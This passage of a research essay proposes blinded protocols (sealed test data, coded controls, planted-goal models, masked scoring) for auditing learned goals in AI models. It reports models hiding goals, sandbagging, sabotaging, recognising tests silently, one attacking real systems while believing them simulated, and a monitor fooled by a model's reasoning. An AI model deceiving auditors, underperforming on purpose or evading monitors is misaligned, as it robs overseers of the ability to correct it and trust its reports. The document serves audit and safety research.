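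Klein and Roodman recommend leaving the development data out of the result if they make up more than about 30% of the total, because those data would still contain any lucky fluctuation that guided the tuning. They also say that the split between development and sealed data must be random, or at least unrelated to the result, and that the development data must resemble the sealed data and be large enough to reveal the main problems.

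Sealing solves the maze auditor's problem with layers. Suppose the corner direction does nothing at any of the network's 15 layers, and she tests each layer on 200 mazes. As in the registration example, chance alone gives each effect a standard error of about 4.6 points. The largest of 15 independent results will on average be 1.74 standard errors above zero:

1.74 × 4.6 ≈ 8 points

| What the auditor reports for a useless direction | Average effect | Chance of reaching 10 points |
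|---|---|---|
| The best of 15 layers, with one offset removed at the end | 8 points | 20% |
| The same layer, tested once on 200 sealed mazes | 0 points | 1.5% |

If she used the same mazes for every layer, the results across layers would be correlated and the 8 points would shrink somewhat. The same inflation affects real effects. If the direction truly added 5 points at every layer, the best layer would appear to add about 13, and testing on the sealed mazes would bring the estimate back to about 5.

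The auditor can still use the open mazes to pick the layer she prefers, but the finding is the number from the sealed mazes. The custodian ensures this by running the final script on the sealed mazes only once and publishing the result.

She needs sealed agents as well as sealed mazes to learn whether her method for finding directions works on other agents. The custodian could train ten agents, let her develop the method on four, and run her script once on each of the other six. She would then report all six results, including any where the script found nothing.

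Sealing protects only against tuning to chance fluctuations. If the program that generates the mazes puts the corner path at the end of a longer straight corridor, the open and sealed mazes share that flaw. An agent that tends to take straight corridors would then seem to seek the corner in both.

### Directions under code

A custodian can also leave every number visible and hide which one belongs to the auditor's hypothesis. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment comparing programmers who wrote their tests before the code with programmers who wrote them afterwards. The analysts received the groups as A and B and the productivity score as "DV1", and learned what the labels stood for only when the analysis was complete.

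In the steering experiment, the custodian mixes the corner direction with 19 random ones and labels them A to T. The auditor tries all 20 at every layer, adjusts the strength, and decides which runs to exclude. She also commits to a score for ranking the directions, such as each one's largest effect at any layer. The custodian reveals which letter was the corner direction only after the auditor has made these choices.

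If the corner direction is no better than the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, however many layers she tried. She may well have chosen a setting that made one of the coded directions look impressive, but she couldn't have chosen it to favour the corner direction. Coding the directions therefore lets her test fairly whether the corner direction does more than a random one. To estimate fairly how much more it does, she needs the sealed mazes, because its current score is the best of 15 layers.

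The random directions have to look like the real one. A direction made of random numbers may hardly affect a network, because it rarely matches the ways the activations normally vary. The custodian can make a better decoy with the auditor's own script. If the script subtracts the average activations in one group of mazes from those in another, she can run it on mazes sorted into groups at random, then scale the result to the length of the real direction.

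A strong effect can unblind the auditor. If direction F sends the agent to the corner in 80% of mazes and the other directions do nothing, she will guess that F is the one she proposed. The custodian can add a few decoys with real effects, such as the reverse of Mini and colleagues' cheese vector, which weakens cheese-seeking and so probably sends the agent to the corner more often. The auditor would leave these decoys out of the final ranking.

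### Errors found after unblinding

Sometimes physicists unblind their data and see at once that they forgot something, such as an obvious cut that would have removed events that are clearly background. Klein and Roodman offer two options. The physicists can keep the events, count them as background and accept a weaker result. Or they can apply the missing cut, work out how the late change affects the statistics, and say in the publication that they made it after unblinding. Ideally, they decide before unblinding which they would do. *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides, also stresses that a blind analysis doesn't forbid correcting a mistake.

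BABAR tried to find such errors earlier. According to Harrison, its physicists normally presented their cuts, expected background and estimated errors to a working group, which had to give permission before they looked at the signal.

Suppose the maze auditor opens the sealed mazes and then discovers that her script counted runs that never reached the fork as corner runs. She should correct the script and report the effect before and after the correction. Since she now knows the result, she can't be sure she would have looked for the bug if the effect had been larger. The custodian can check the corrected result by generating 200 new mazes and running the corrected script on them.

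### Golub's objections

In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, the physicist R. Golub (2023) doubts that his field needs blind analysis. Responding to Klein and Roodman's review, he argues that bias toward earlier results may not be a problem in physics. He points out that the big jumps in their historical plots coincide with big improvements in accuracy, which suggests that the jumps came from new techniques rather than from physicists becoming more willing to disagree with their predecessors.

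He also thinks blinding makes errors harder to find. KTeV had to remove its secret sign early because the physicists couldn't fully evaluate their errors without knowing which way the result moved. He also repeats a story from Klein and Roodman about a team searching for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that the decay happened less than once in a million times, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen it about once in 10,000 times. When a team member changed the settings, the signal was clear and "could have been seen on the first day".

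Golub's most pointed example is a 1985 test of Newton's law of gravity at the University of California, Irvine. The physicists knew the mass of one test mass, about 43 grams, only to within 1%, while someone outside the group held the exact figure. They finished the analysis before obtaining the figure and calculating the result. They later improved the analysis and published the improvements, but still published the original result. Golub concludes that they published an analysis "known to be wrong" just because they had done it blind.

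Klein and Roodman had rejected that practice 18 years earlier, writing that there is no reason to publish a result known to be wrong. Their account of the Irvine experiment mentions improvements but no error, and a result can be less refined without being wrong. Golub's complaint does reflect a real risk that a team will feel bound to a number it no longer considers its best. The simplest remedy is to publish the blind result and the improved one together.

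Klein and Roodman also anticipate his more general objections in their review. Physicists can estimate most sources of error and allow for them, but nobody can estimate an experimenter's bias, so they can only prevent it. As experiments become more expensive, a biased result may stand for years before anyone repeats the work. Klein and Roodman accept that hiding too much is harmful and advise hiding as little as possible. KTeV in effect followed that advice when it gave up the secret sign and kept the offset. The pion story is weak evidence against blinding, because the team member who told it describes looking in the wrong place and doesn't mention a hidden result.

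Golub is right that the clustering of old measurements proves little. But he doesn't discuss the split A2 or the zeta, two cases where the choice of data or cuts produced the signal. He ends by quoting his mentor, who said that experimental physics "was really all about Character", but readers can't easily check a researcher's character, particularly when a company audits its own model.

### A trial of blinding against pre-registration

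Klein and Roodman give examples, but no controlled comparison of blind and open analyses. Psychologists have since tested blinding against pre-registration. In Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers's *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), 120 teams analysed the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries to find out whether religious people report higher well-being, and whether this depends on how their country regards religion.

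The researchers randomly assigned each team to pre-registration or blinding. The 61 pre-registration teams described their planned analysis in a form before seeing the data. The 59 blinding teams received the real survey with the well-being scores shuffled among people in the same country. They could study missing answers, odd values and differences between countries, but the shuffling removed the link between religion and well-being within each country. They wrote and submitted a working analysis script. Both groups then received the true data.

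| | Pre-registration | Analysis blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours planning | 8.9 | 19.3 |
| Average hours in total | 23.9 | 33.1 |
| Teams that departed from their plan | 24 of 61 (39%) | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| Teams that changed which data to exclude | 10 | 1 |

The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and on fewer points when they did. The published analysis gives a Bayes factor of 71 for this, meaning the data were 71 times as likely if blinding reduces departures as if it makes no difference. Judging by the last row, this may be because good rules for excluding data are hard to write before seeing any, and the blinded teams had seen the data.

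Sarafoglou and colleagues expected blinding to save time because the teams wouldn't have to write a separate plan. They concluded that both methods took about the same time, with a Bayes factor of 13. That factor compares "no difference" with "blinding is quicker", so it is strong evidence against a saving but doesn't rule out that blinding is slower. The blinding teams spent nine more hours on average, but the times varied so widely that a further test was inconclusive.

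The teams reported their own hours and departures from their plans, and 53 of the 173 that signed up never finished. The trial had no group that worked without either precaution, so it can't show that blinding made the answers more accurate. But it does show that people who can see the shape of their data make plans they can follow. An auditor would probably benefit in the same way, because she can't easily predict how an edit will affect a network.

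Blinding may also help people who expect different answers to agree on a method. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) consider this use for researchers and those who replicate their work in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*. Similarly, a developer and an outside auditor could agree on the details of a steering test while neither knows which choice would favour their side.

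### When nobody knows where to look

All the steering examples so far begin with a suspected goal. Without one, the custodian doesn't know which runs to hide and has no corner direction to label with a code.

Physicists have this difficulty when they look for new particles. A new particle appears as a bump somewhere in a range of masses, and nobody knows in advance which masses to hide. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, since several bumps have turned out to be artefacts. Klein and Roodman find that only one of the methods they review, sealing part of the data, can readily be used for these searches. They also say that their techniques can't be applied where people select events by inspecting them one at a time. Much interpretability research works that way. Mini and colleagues, for example, chose 11 channels by eye.

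An auditor studying what a network has learned to pursue therefore has to explore before she tests, but if the goal rarely shows, sealing material for the test may leave her with no examples of it to explore. Suppose a language model acts on its proxy goal in only ten of 1,000 test situations. If the custodian opens a random 10% of them for exploration, the chance that the auditor sees none of the ten is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If the custodian opens half, that chance falls to 0.1%, but only about five of the ten remain for the test, too few to measure an effect.

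Even a well-chosen blind can't help the auditor test a hypothesis she hasn't thought of. She might show on sealed mazes that an edit sends the agent to the corner, but never learn that the agent also avoids dead ends.

### What blinding costs

The software for a single offset is simple, but someone who isn't doing the analysis has to control it. At J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator laboratory, physicists measuring a microwave frequency wrote a program that adds a secret number to the frequency they type in and hides the instrument's display. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) says that someone outside the collaboration keeps the encrypted number. The person who wrote the program and the person who holds the password can't take part in the analysis. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post about psychology research, also says that blinding needs at least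 two parties.

For a maze agent, a competent programmer could probably write the server, the offsets and the codes in a few days. Testing 20 directions at 15 layers on 200 mazes takes 60,000 runs for each strength, which is easy for a small network. But for a large language model, the same design would require 60,000 conversations for each strength.

Sealing mazes costs almost nothing, but test situations for a language model are scarcer. Suppose a developer has 300 and seals 200 of them. With the same 30% base rate as in the maze example, the standard errors would be:

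| Situations used | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|
| All 300, with nothing sealed | 3.7 points |
| The 200 sealed ones | 4.6 points |
| The 100 left for tuning | 6.5 points |

The auditor would have to choose her layer and strength from noisier results, and the final figure would be less precise than if she had used all the data. In return, its error would come only from chance, not from her choices.

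Symmetry reports that blind analyses are harder to design and take longer to finish, and that some scientists resent spending hours on fake data. Klein and Roodman say that in their examples the work slowed only because people checked it more carefully before unblinding. An audit shortly before a model's release may not leave time for that, since the auditor can't give even a provisional answer until she has settled her method. As with coded models, a safety officer outside the test could see the hidden results in the meantime and act on anything dangerous.

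## One audit that combines the practices, its costs and its leaks

A developer can combine all these practices in one audit of a learned goal, and can draw on several blinded audits of language models that researchers have run since 2025.

### Blinded audits of language models so far

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. Four teams looked for the goal without knowing what it was, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. A finding made with access to the training data is therefore weak evidence that tools for studying a model's internals work.

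*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. A blue team of the same size had to identify those two, and a referee enforced the rules.

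After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right, no better than tossing a coin. After the game, the researchers tried other methods, some of which looked promising, but they warn that this isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

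Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter form of Anthropic's own pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to classify the models. He got all five right, which someone guessing without knowing the number of saboteurs would do once in 32 tries. The auditor worked from conversations and the models' written reasoning, so we can learn little about interpretability tools from his success.

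Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, includes this exercise among several that used planted models. In the most recent exercise, the planted model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's separate monitoring of model use caught it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the auditors in that exercise knew they had a planted model.

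All these exercises test the audit process. In an ordinary pre-release audit, the auditor has one model and knows which it is.

### From rehearsal to unblinding

The combined protocol has five roles. A builder trains the models. A custodian holds the sealed test situations and the key that links each model's code name to its training. An auditor examines the models, and two scorers judge her findings. A safety officer sees the key and everything the auditor files, and can step in if a model does something dangerous.

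| Step | What happens | What becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal | The builder and custodian send a few easy models through every step and look for leaks | The procedure |
| 2. Registration | The auditor registers her tools and thresholds. The custodian registers the rule for accepting models and ten possible answers for the scorers, including "no unusual goal" | The rules |
| 3. Building | A coin toss decides whether each of eight models gets a planted goal or harmless training. A script applies the acceptance rule and assigns random codes | The set of models |
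| 4. Internals | A server returns calculations on the weights, and early and middle activations on neutral inputs | The auditor's first finding on each model |
| 5. Behaviour | The auditor tests the models in open situations and tunes her method | Her second finding, with a reason for every change, and her script |
| 6. Sealed test | The custodian runs the script once on situations the auditor has never seen | The test result |
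| 7. Scoring | The scorers match each finding to one of the ten answers, without knowing which model, tool or auditor it came from | The scores |
| 8. Unblinding | The custodian releases the key, registrations, test results and scores together | The blinded result. Any later analysis is exploratory |

As in sequential unmasking, the first finding is for evaluating the tools and the second is the auditor's best judgement. The custodian withholds training history until unblinding because it would reveal which models have planted goals.

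The auditor should attach a probability to each finding, and the scoring rule should reward honest ones. Taylor and colleagues required their blue team to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%. They suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence to have a chance of winning. A squared penalty avoids this:

penalty = (stated probability − truth)²

The auditor's penalty is the squared difference between the probability she states and the truth, which is 1 if the model has a planted goal and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%, so exaggerating her confidence raises her expected penalty.

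### A small version and a full version

An academic group can run the small version of the audit on eight coded maze agents. One researcher builds the agents and acts as custodian, another audits them, and two colleagues from elsewhere score the findings. The custodian can send files of activations instead of running a server, and can generate sealed mazes at almost no cost. The group doesn't need a safety officer, because the agents can only move through mazes.

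A group that prefers language models can start from the code and the smaller, 14-billion-parameter versions of the planted models that Sheshadri and colleagues released. It should plant its own goals, since anyone can read the published list.

In the full version, all eight models are copies of the one awaiting release. The builder plants goals in about half of them and gives the rest harmless extra training. The second group serves as controls, used to measure false alarms. Since each control is nearly the same as the release model, the auditor is also auditing that model without knowing it.

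The controls have to resemble the planted models in general behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues used benign models that misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. They note that if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version, anyone could have picked out the saboteurs from their average scores.

After unblinding, the auditor examines the unaltered release model with nothing hidden, and the developer bases its decision on everything known by then.

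### What each practice buys

| Practice | Error it prevents | Extra people | Extra models and computing | Delay | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing information in order | Reading the expected goal into the internals | A custodian who understands the network | A server that logs requests | Days | None by the end, but the auditor starts with fewer clues |
| Planted-goal models | Trusting a method that misses goals | A builder | One model per test | Weeks | None |
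| Coded controls | Trusting a method that sees goals everywhere | Someone to hold the key | One model per control | Weeks | Which model is which, until the end |
| Masked scoring | Generous marking | Two scorers | None | Hours | The scorers don't see the auditor's full reasoning |
| Pre-registration | Changing the claim to fit the result | Someone to store and check the form | New test material | A day or two | None, but unplanned analyses carry less weight |
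| Blind analysis with a sealed test | Tuning the method towards the wanted result | Someone to run the final script | Spare test situations | Days | The auditor can't tune on the sealed situations |

An illustrative budget needs some assumptions:

- An hour of anyone's time costs $100.
- The coin tosses produce four planted models and four controls.
- The auditor spends 40 hours on each large model and eight on each maze agent. (Taylor and colleagues' blue team had 48 hours per model over both phases.)
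- The developer would have audited the release model anyway, so the hours for one control aren't an extra cost.
- Retraining and running each large model costs $2,000 in computing. Each maze agent costs $30.
- The builder needs 3,000 conversations for each large model and 3,000 that all eight share. At 1,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, these cost $270.
- Writing a sealed situation for a language model takes 15 minutes, and the full version needs 200.
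- The server for a large model takes two weeks to build, and the auditor spends two hours per model writing up findings between releases.

| Practice | Small version, hours | Full version, hours | Full version, data and computing | Full version, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes and key | 4 | 4 | – | $400 |
| Masked scoring | 7 | 7 | – | $700 |
| Pre-registration | 10 | 15 | – | $1,500 |
| Rehearsal | 8 | 40 | – | $4,000 |
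| Sealed test | 2 | 50 | – | $5,000 |
| Releasing information in order | 16 | 96 | – | $9,600 |
| Four control models | 28 | 130 | $8,135 | $21,135 |
| Four planted-goal models | 40 | 200 | $8,135 | $28,135 |
| Total | 115 | 542 | $16,270 | $70,470 |

The small version takes about three weeks of one person's work and $240 of computing. The full version adds about $70,000 to an open audit that would have cost $4,000. That increase is large relative to the open audit's cost but small for a company that trains frontier models. Delay may matter more to the company, because one auditor would need eight weeks for eight models.

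Masked scoring is the best value of these practices. It costs $700, and the evidence from clinical trials is strongest for blinding the people who judge outcomes. But scorers need a known answer to mark against, which planted models provide. A developer that can't afford planted models should instead pay for pre-registration and a sealed test, which together cost $6,500 and work on a single model whose goal nobody knows.

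Planted models and controls make up 70% of the cost, but without them the developer can't estimate how often its auditor misses a goal or reports one that isn't there.

### How the secret gets out

The auditor may recognise a model or the way someone trained it. Taylor and colleagues barred their blue team from identifying the public models the red team had started from, since the blue team could then have compared scores with the originals. The red team also disguised one benign model, a copy of a small Llama model, by adding layers that did nothing, to make it look bigger. The blue team became 95% confident that this model was sandbagging, perhaps because it performed poorly for its apparent size. A disguise can therefore cause a false alarm, so the custodian should first test it on someone outside the audit.

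File names and release notes can reveal a model's condition. Some of the names Taylor and colleagues used accidentally matched codenames from the institute's earlier tests, and an auditor who remembered Cedar from an earlier test might have drawn conclusions from the name. Random codes avoid this if the custodian also removes training settings and system prompts that differ between models.

Answers can leak in conversation, especially in a small company where the builder and auditor eat lunch together. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the auditor was also a co-author. Nothing suggests that he learned the answers early, but an outside reader has to take that on trust. Taylor and colleagues ran a trial game partly to look for gaps in their information barriers, and blue team members had to disclose anything they learned by accident. An auditor who hears something should report it, and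 the custodian should replace the affected model instead of asking her to disregard what she heard.

Blinding can also fail if the audited model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, much as a trial can be unblinded when patients work out who is getting the drug. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools showed Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so an auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed it.

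When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations connected with recognising tests, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic relies mainly on records of real use inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. These records contain few extreme situations, so they may not reveal a goal that appears only in such situations.

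Suppression can also produce misleading results. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. An auditor who steers a model to stop it recognising tests should therefore steer the controls in the same way.

The custodian can check how well the disguise works by asking a judge to tell audit conversations from real ones. Researchers at Anthropic use a measure of this kind, called realism win rate. In the protocol, this leak can't affect calculations on the weights, because the model isn't running, but it can affect activations, so the neutral inputs should look like ordinary use.

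### AI agents as blinded auditors

A custodian can give a new copy of an AI agent exactly the permitted information, log everything it reads, and run the same audit many times. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an auditing agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* and tested it on Marks and colleagues' model. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

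Repeated runs make it easy to report only the best one. If ten agents work independently and each has a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one will find it 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). If each also has a 5% chance of reporting a goal that isn't there, at least one will do so 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The auditor should therefore register the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

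What an agent sees first can shape what it looks for. Bricken and colleagues found that their agents fixated on early hypotheses. In AuditBench, some agents could read summaries of conversations from the auditing program Petri. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of those that read them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model sought to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. This is good evidence for giving AI auditors information in a fixed order, with other people's suspicions last.

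During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation despite strong signs that it was real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same signs, one at a time and without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This is further evidence that a fresh copy can correct a judgement that the original reached partly because of its task and history.

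A fresh copy of the agent still has what it learned in training, which may have included material about a published model, its planted goal or the methods for finding it. The custodian can test for this by giving the agent its usual instructions but no access to the model. If the agent picks the right goal out of ten much more than 10% of the time, it is using prior knowledge or clues in the instructions. Using goals invented after the agent's training ended reduces the risk of prior knowledge.

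An agent with web access can also look up the answer. Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding leaked answers to some test problems. When it removed the leaks and ran the problems again, 8 of the 11 answers remained correct.

Developers can contaminate a test by tuning the agent on it. Bricken and colleagues used Marks and colleagues' model for both development and testing, and acknowledge that the results may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models, including the one that argued against AI regulation. The sparse autoencoder's success on that model is therefore weaker evidence for the tool than success on a model not used for tuning would be.

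An AI scorer may share the auditor's assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, criticises Anthropic for relying largely on evaluators from the same model family, because their agreement may reflect what they have in common. In its risk report, Anthropic considers a different problem, that Claude models might deliberately cover for one another, and judges it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in important settings and found no sign of this. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling and other methods that didn't depend on the AI's scores. Such a review can catch tampering but would be less likely to catch a mistake that also seems reasonable to the human readers.

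The audited model can also influence the scorer directly. When Anthropic ran one of its new AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because it believed the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. This is another reason to keep the audit record out of an AI scorer's prompt. The scorer should also come from a different model family from the auditor.

AI agents would also make the full version cheaper. One person working at the pace of Treutlein and colleagues' auditor could review an agent's work on eight models in just over three hours. If the agent generated 2,100 conversations of 10,000 tokens for each model, the extra cost of the full version would fall from about $70,000 to $44,000.

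That may be optimistic. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs weren't hiding, but the agent working alone flagged only one of the three. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always described the other two's sabotage, but its overall report left that out. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Hidden goals would probably take longer to find.

### When several explanations fit

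Suppose a maze agent has two separate sets of channels, A and B, and either can steer it to the corner. An auditor who disables A sees no change, because B takes over, and may conclude that A doesn't matter. Another auditor studies A by itself and finds it is enough to produce the behaviour. Blinding can't resolve their disagreement, because neither auditor cheated or saw anything that blinding would have hidden.

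*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It affects methods that intervene on a network. Probes and sparse autoencoders more often suffer from underspecification, where many explanations fit the available data equally well. Researchers who searched exhaustively for explanations of a behaviour in very small networks found many that contradict one another.

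Better checks on a single explanation don't necessarily help. Lan and colleagues describe a test of minimality, which checks whether removing any part of a proposed circuit makes it match the network less well, but set A and set B could both pass it.

Blinding could even hide the problem. If two blinded auditors use the same tool, they may both find set A and take their agreement as confirmation. The custodian should have them use different tools and shouldn't automatically treat disagreement as an error.

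The paper suggests reducing underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by preferring the simplest. For overdetermination, it suggests more targeted interventions, such as disabling both sets of channels at once. The auditor can register these interventions along with the rival explanations she expects them to separate. Her report should list every explanation that the interventions did not rule out.

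### Goals without an answer key

The custodian's key lists the goals the builder planted, but nobody has a list of the goals that arose by themselves. In the full version, if the auditor reports the same unusual goal in all four controls, her reports count as four false alarms under the key. But all the controls are copies of the release model, so she may have found a real goal that nobody planted.

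Sheshadri and colleagues mention a similar difficulty, since their base model had its own quirks, which agents could report. In another Anthropic exercise, a quick review found concerning behaviour in four deliberately misaligned models and, to a lesser degree, in the four models meant as a baseline.

A custodian who sees the same finding across the controls should therefore pass it on for open investigation before counting it as an error. Running the auditor's method on another developer's model can help. If the same goal turns up there, the method may be producing it. If it doesn't, the auditor can predict how the release model will act in new situations, and the custodian can test those predictions.

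The Mythos 5 incident shows how unclear the answer can remain even after something has gone wrong. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. In July 2026 the company said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and regretted having relied on the models' statements. Its study of the model's internals only weakly suggested a mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state, and there was no sealed answer to check that finding against.

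A good score on planted goals is therefore only indirect evidence about natural ones. Planted goals may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves clear traces. They may also be harder to find. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to underperform, whereas a model that arrives at sandbagging through reasoning might reveal it in what it writes. Taylor and colleagues think the difference could go either way.

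### Who could hold the key

A custodian must be skilled enough to prepare models and inputs, and have no stake in whether the release goes ahead. She must also control the key from the start and be free to publish failures.

A separate team inside the company could do the job, as the Quality Division does in Houston. This is quick and protects trade secrets, but the team's managers may also want the release to go ahead. Another developer would have the skill, and Anthropic has already assessed OpenAI's models, including o3, alongside its own. But a competitor would gain from a delay, and few companies would hand over an unreleased model. A government institute has less to gain, and the UK institute has experience running such games.

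Independent evaluators are another possibility. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

These are good terms for an investigator, who needs to see everything. A custodian has to decide what others may see, so she also needs control of the server and its log. Laws and company pledges that provide for outside auditors or embedded evaluators could create a custodian's position, but only if they grant that control as well as access.

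An evaluator embedded in the company could watch the server and check that nobody runs the model outside that server. She would also hear office gossip and might come to depend on the company's goodwill. These problems matter less for a custodian than for an auditor, because the custodian already knows the answers and only has to keep them secret.

The same person can't both hold the key and do the auditing. If a law or pledge brings in a single outside organisation, the developer has to choose which job to give it. If the outsider audits while the developer holds the key, the developer could adjust the models or the list of answers to get the score it wants. Readers can trust the score more if the outsider holds the key and the developer's own staff do the auditing. In a blinded audit, the outsider is therefore more useful as custodian of the key, provided that the contract lets it publish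 the results without the developer's approval.
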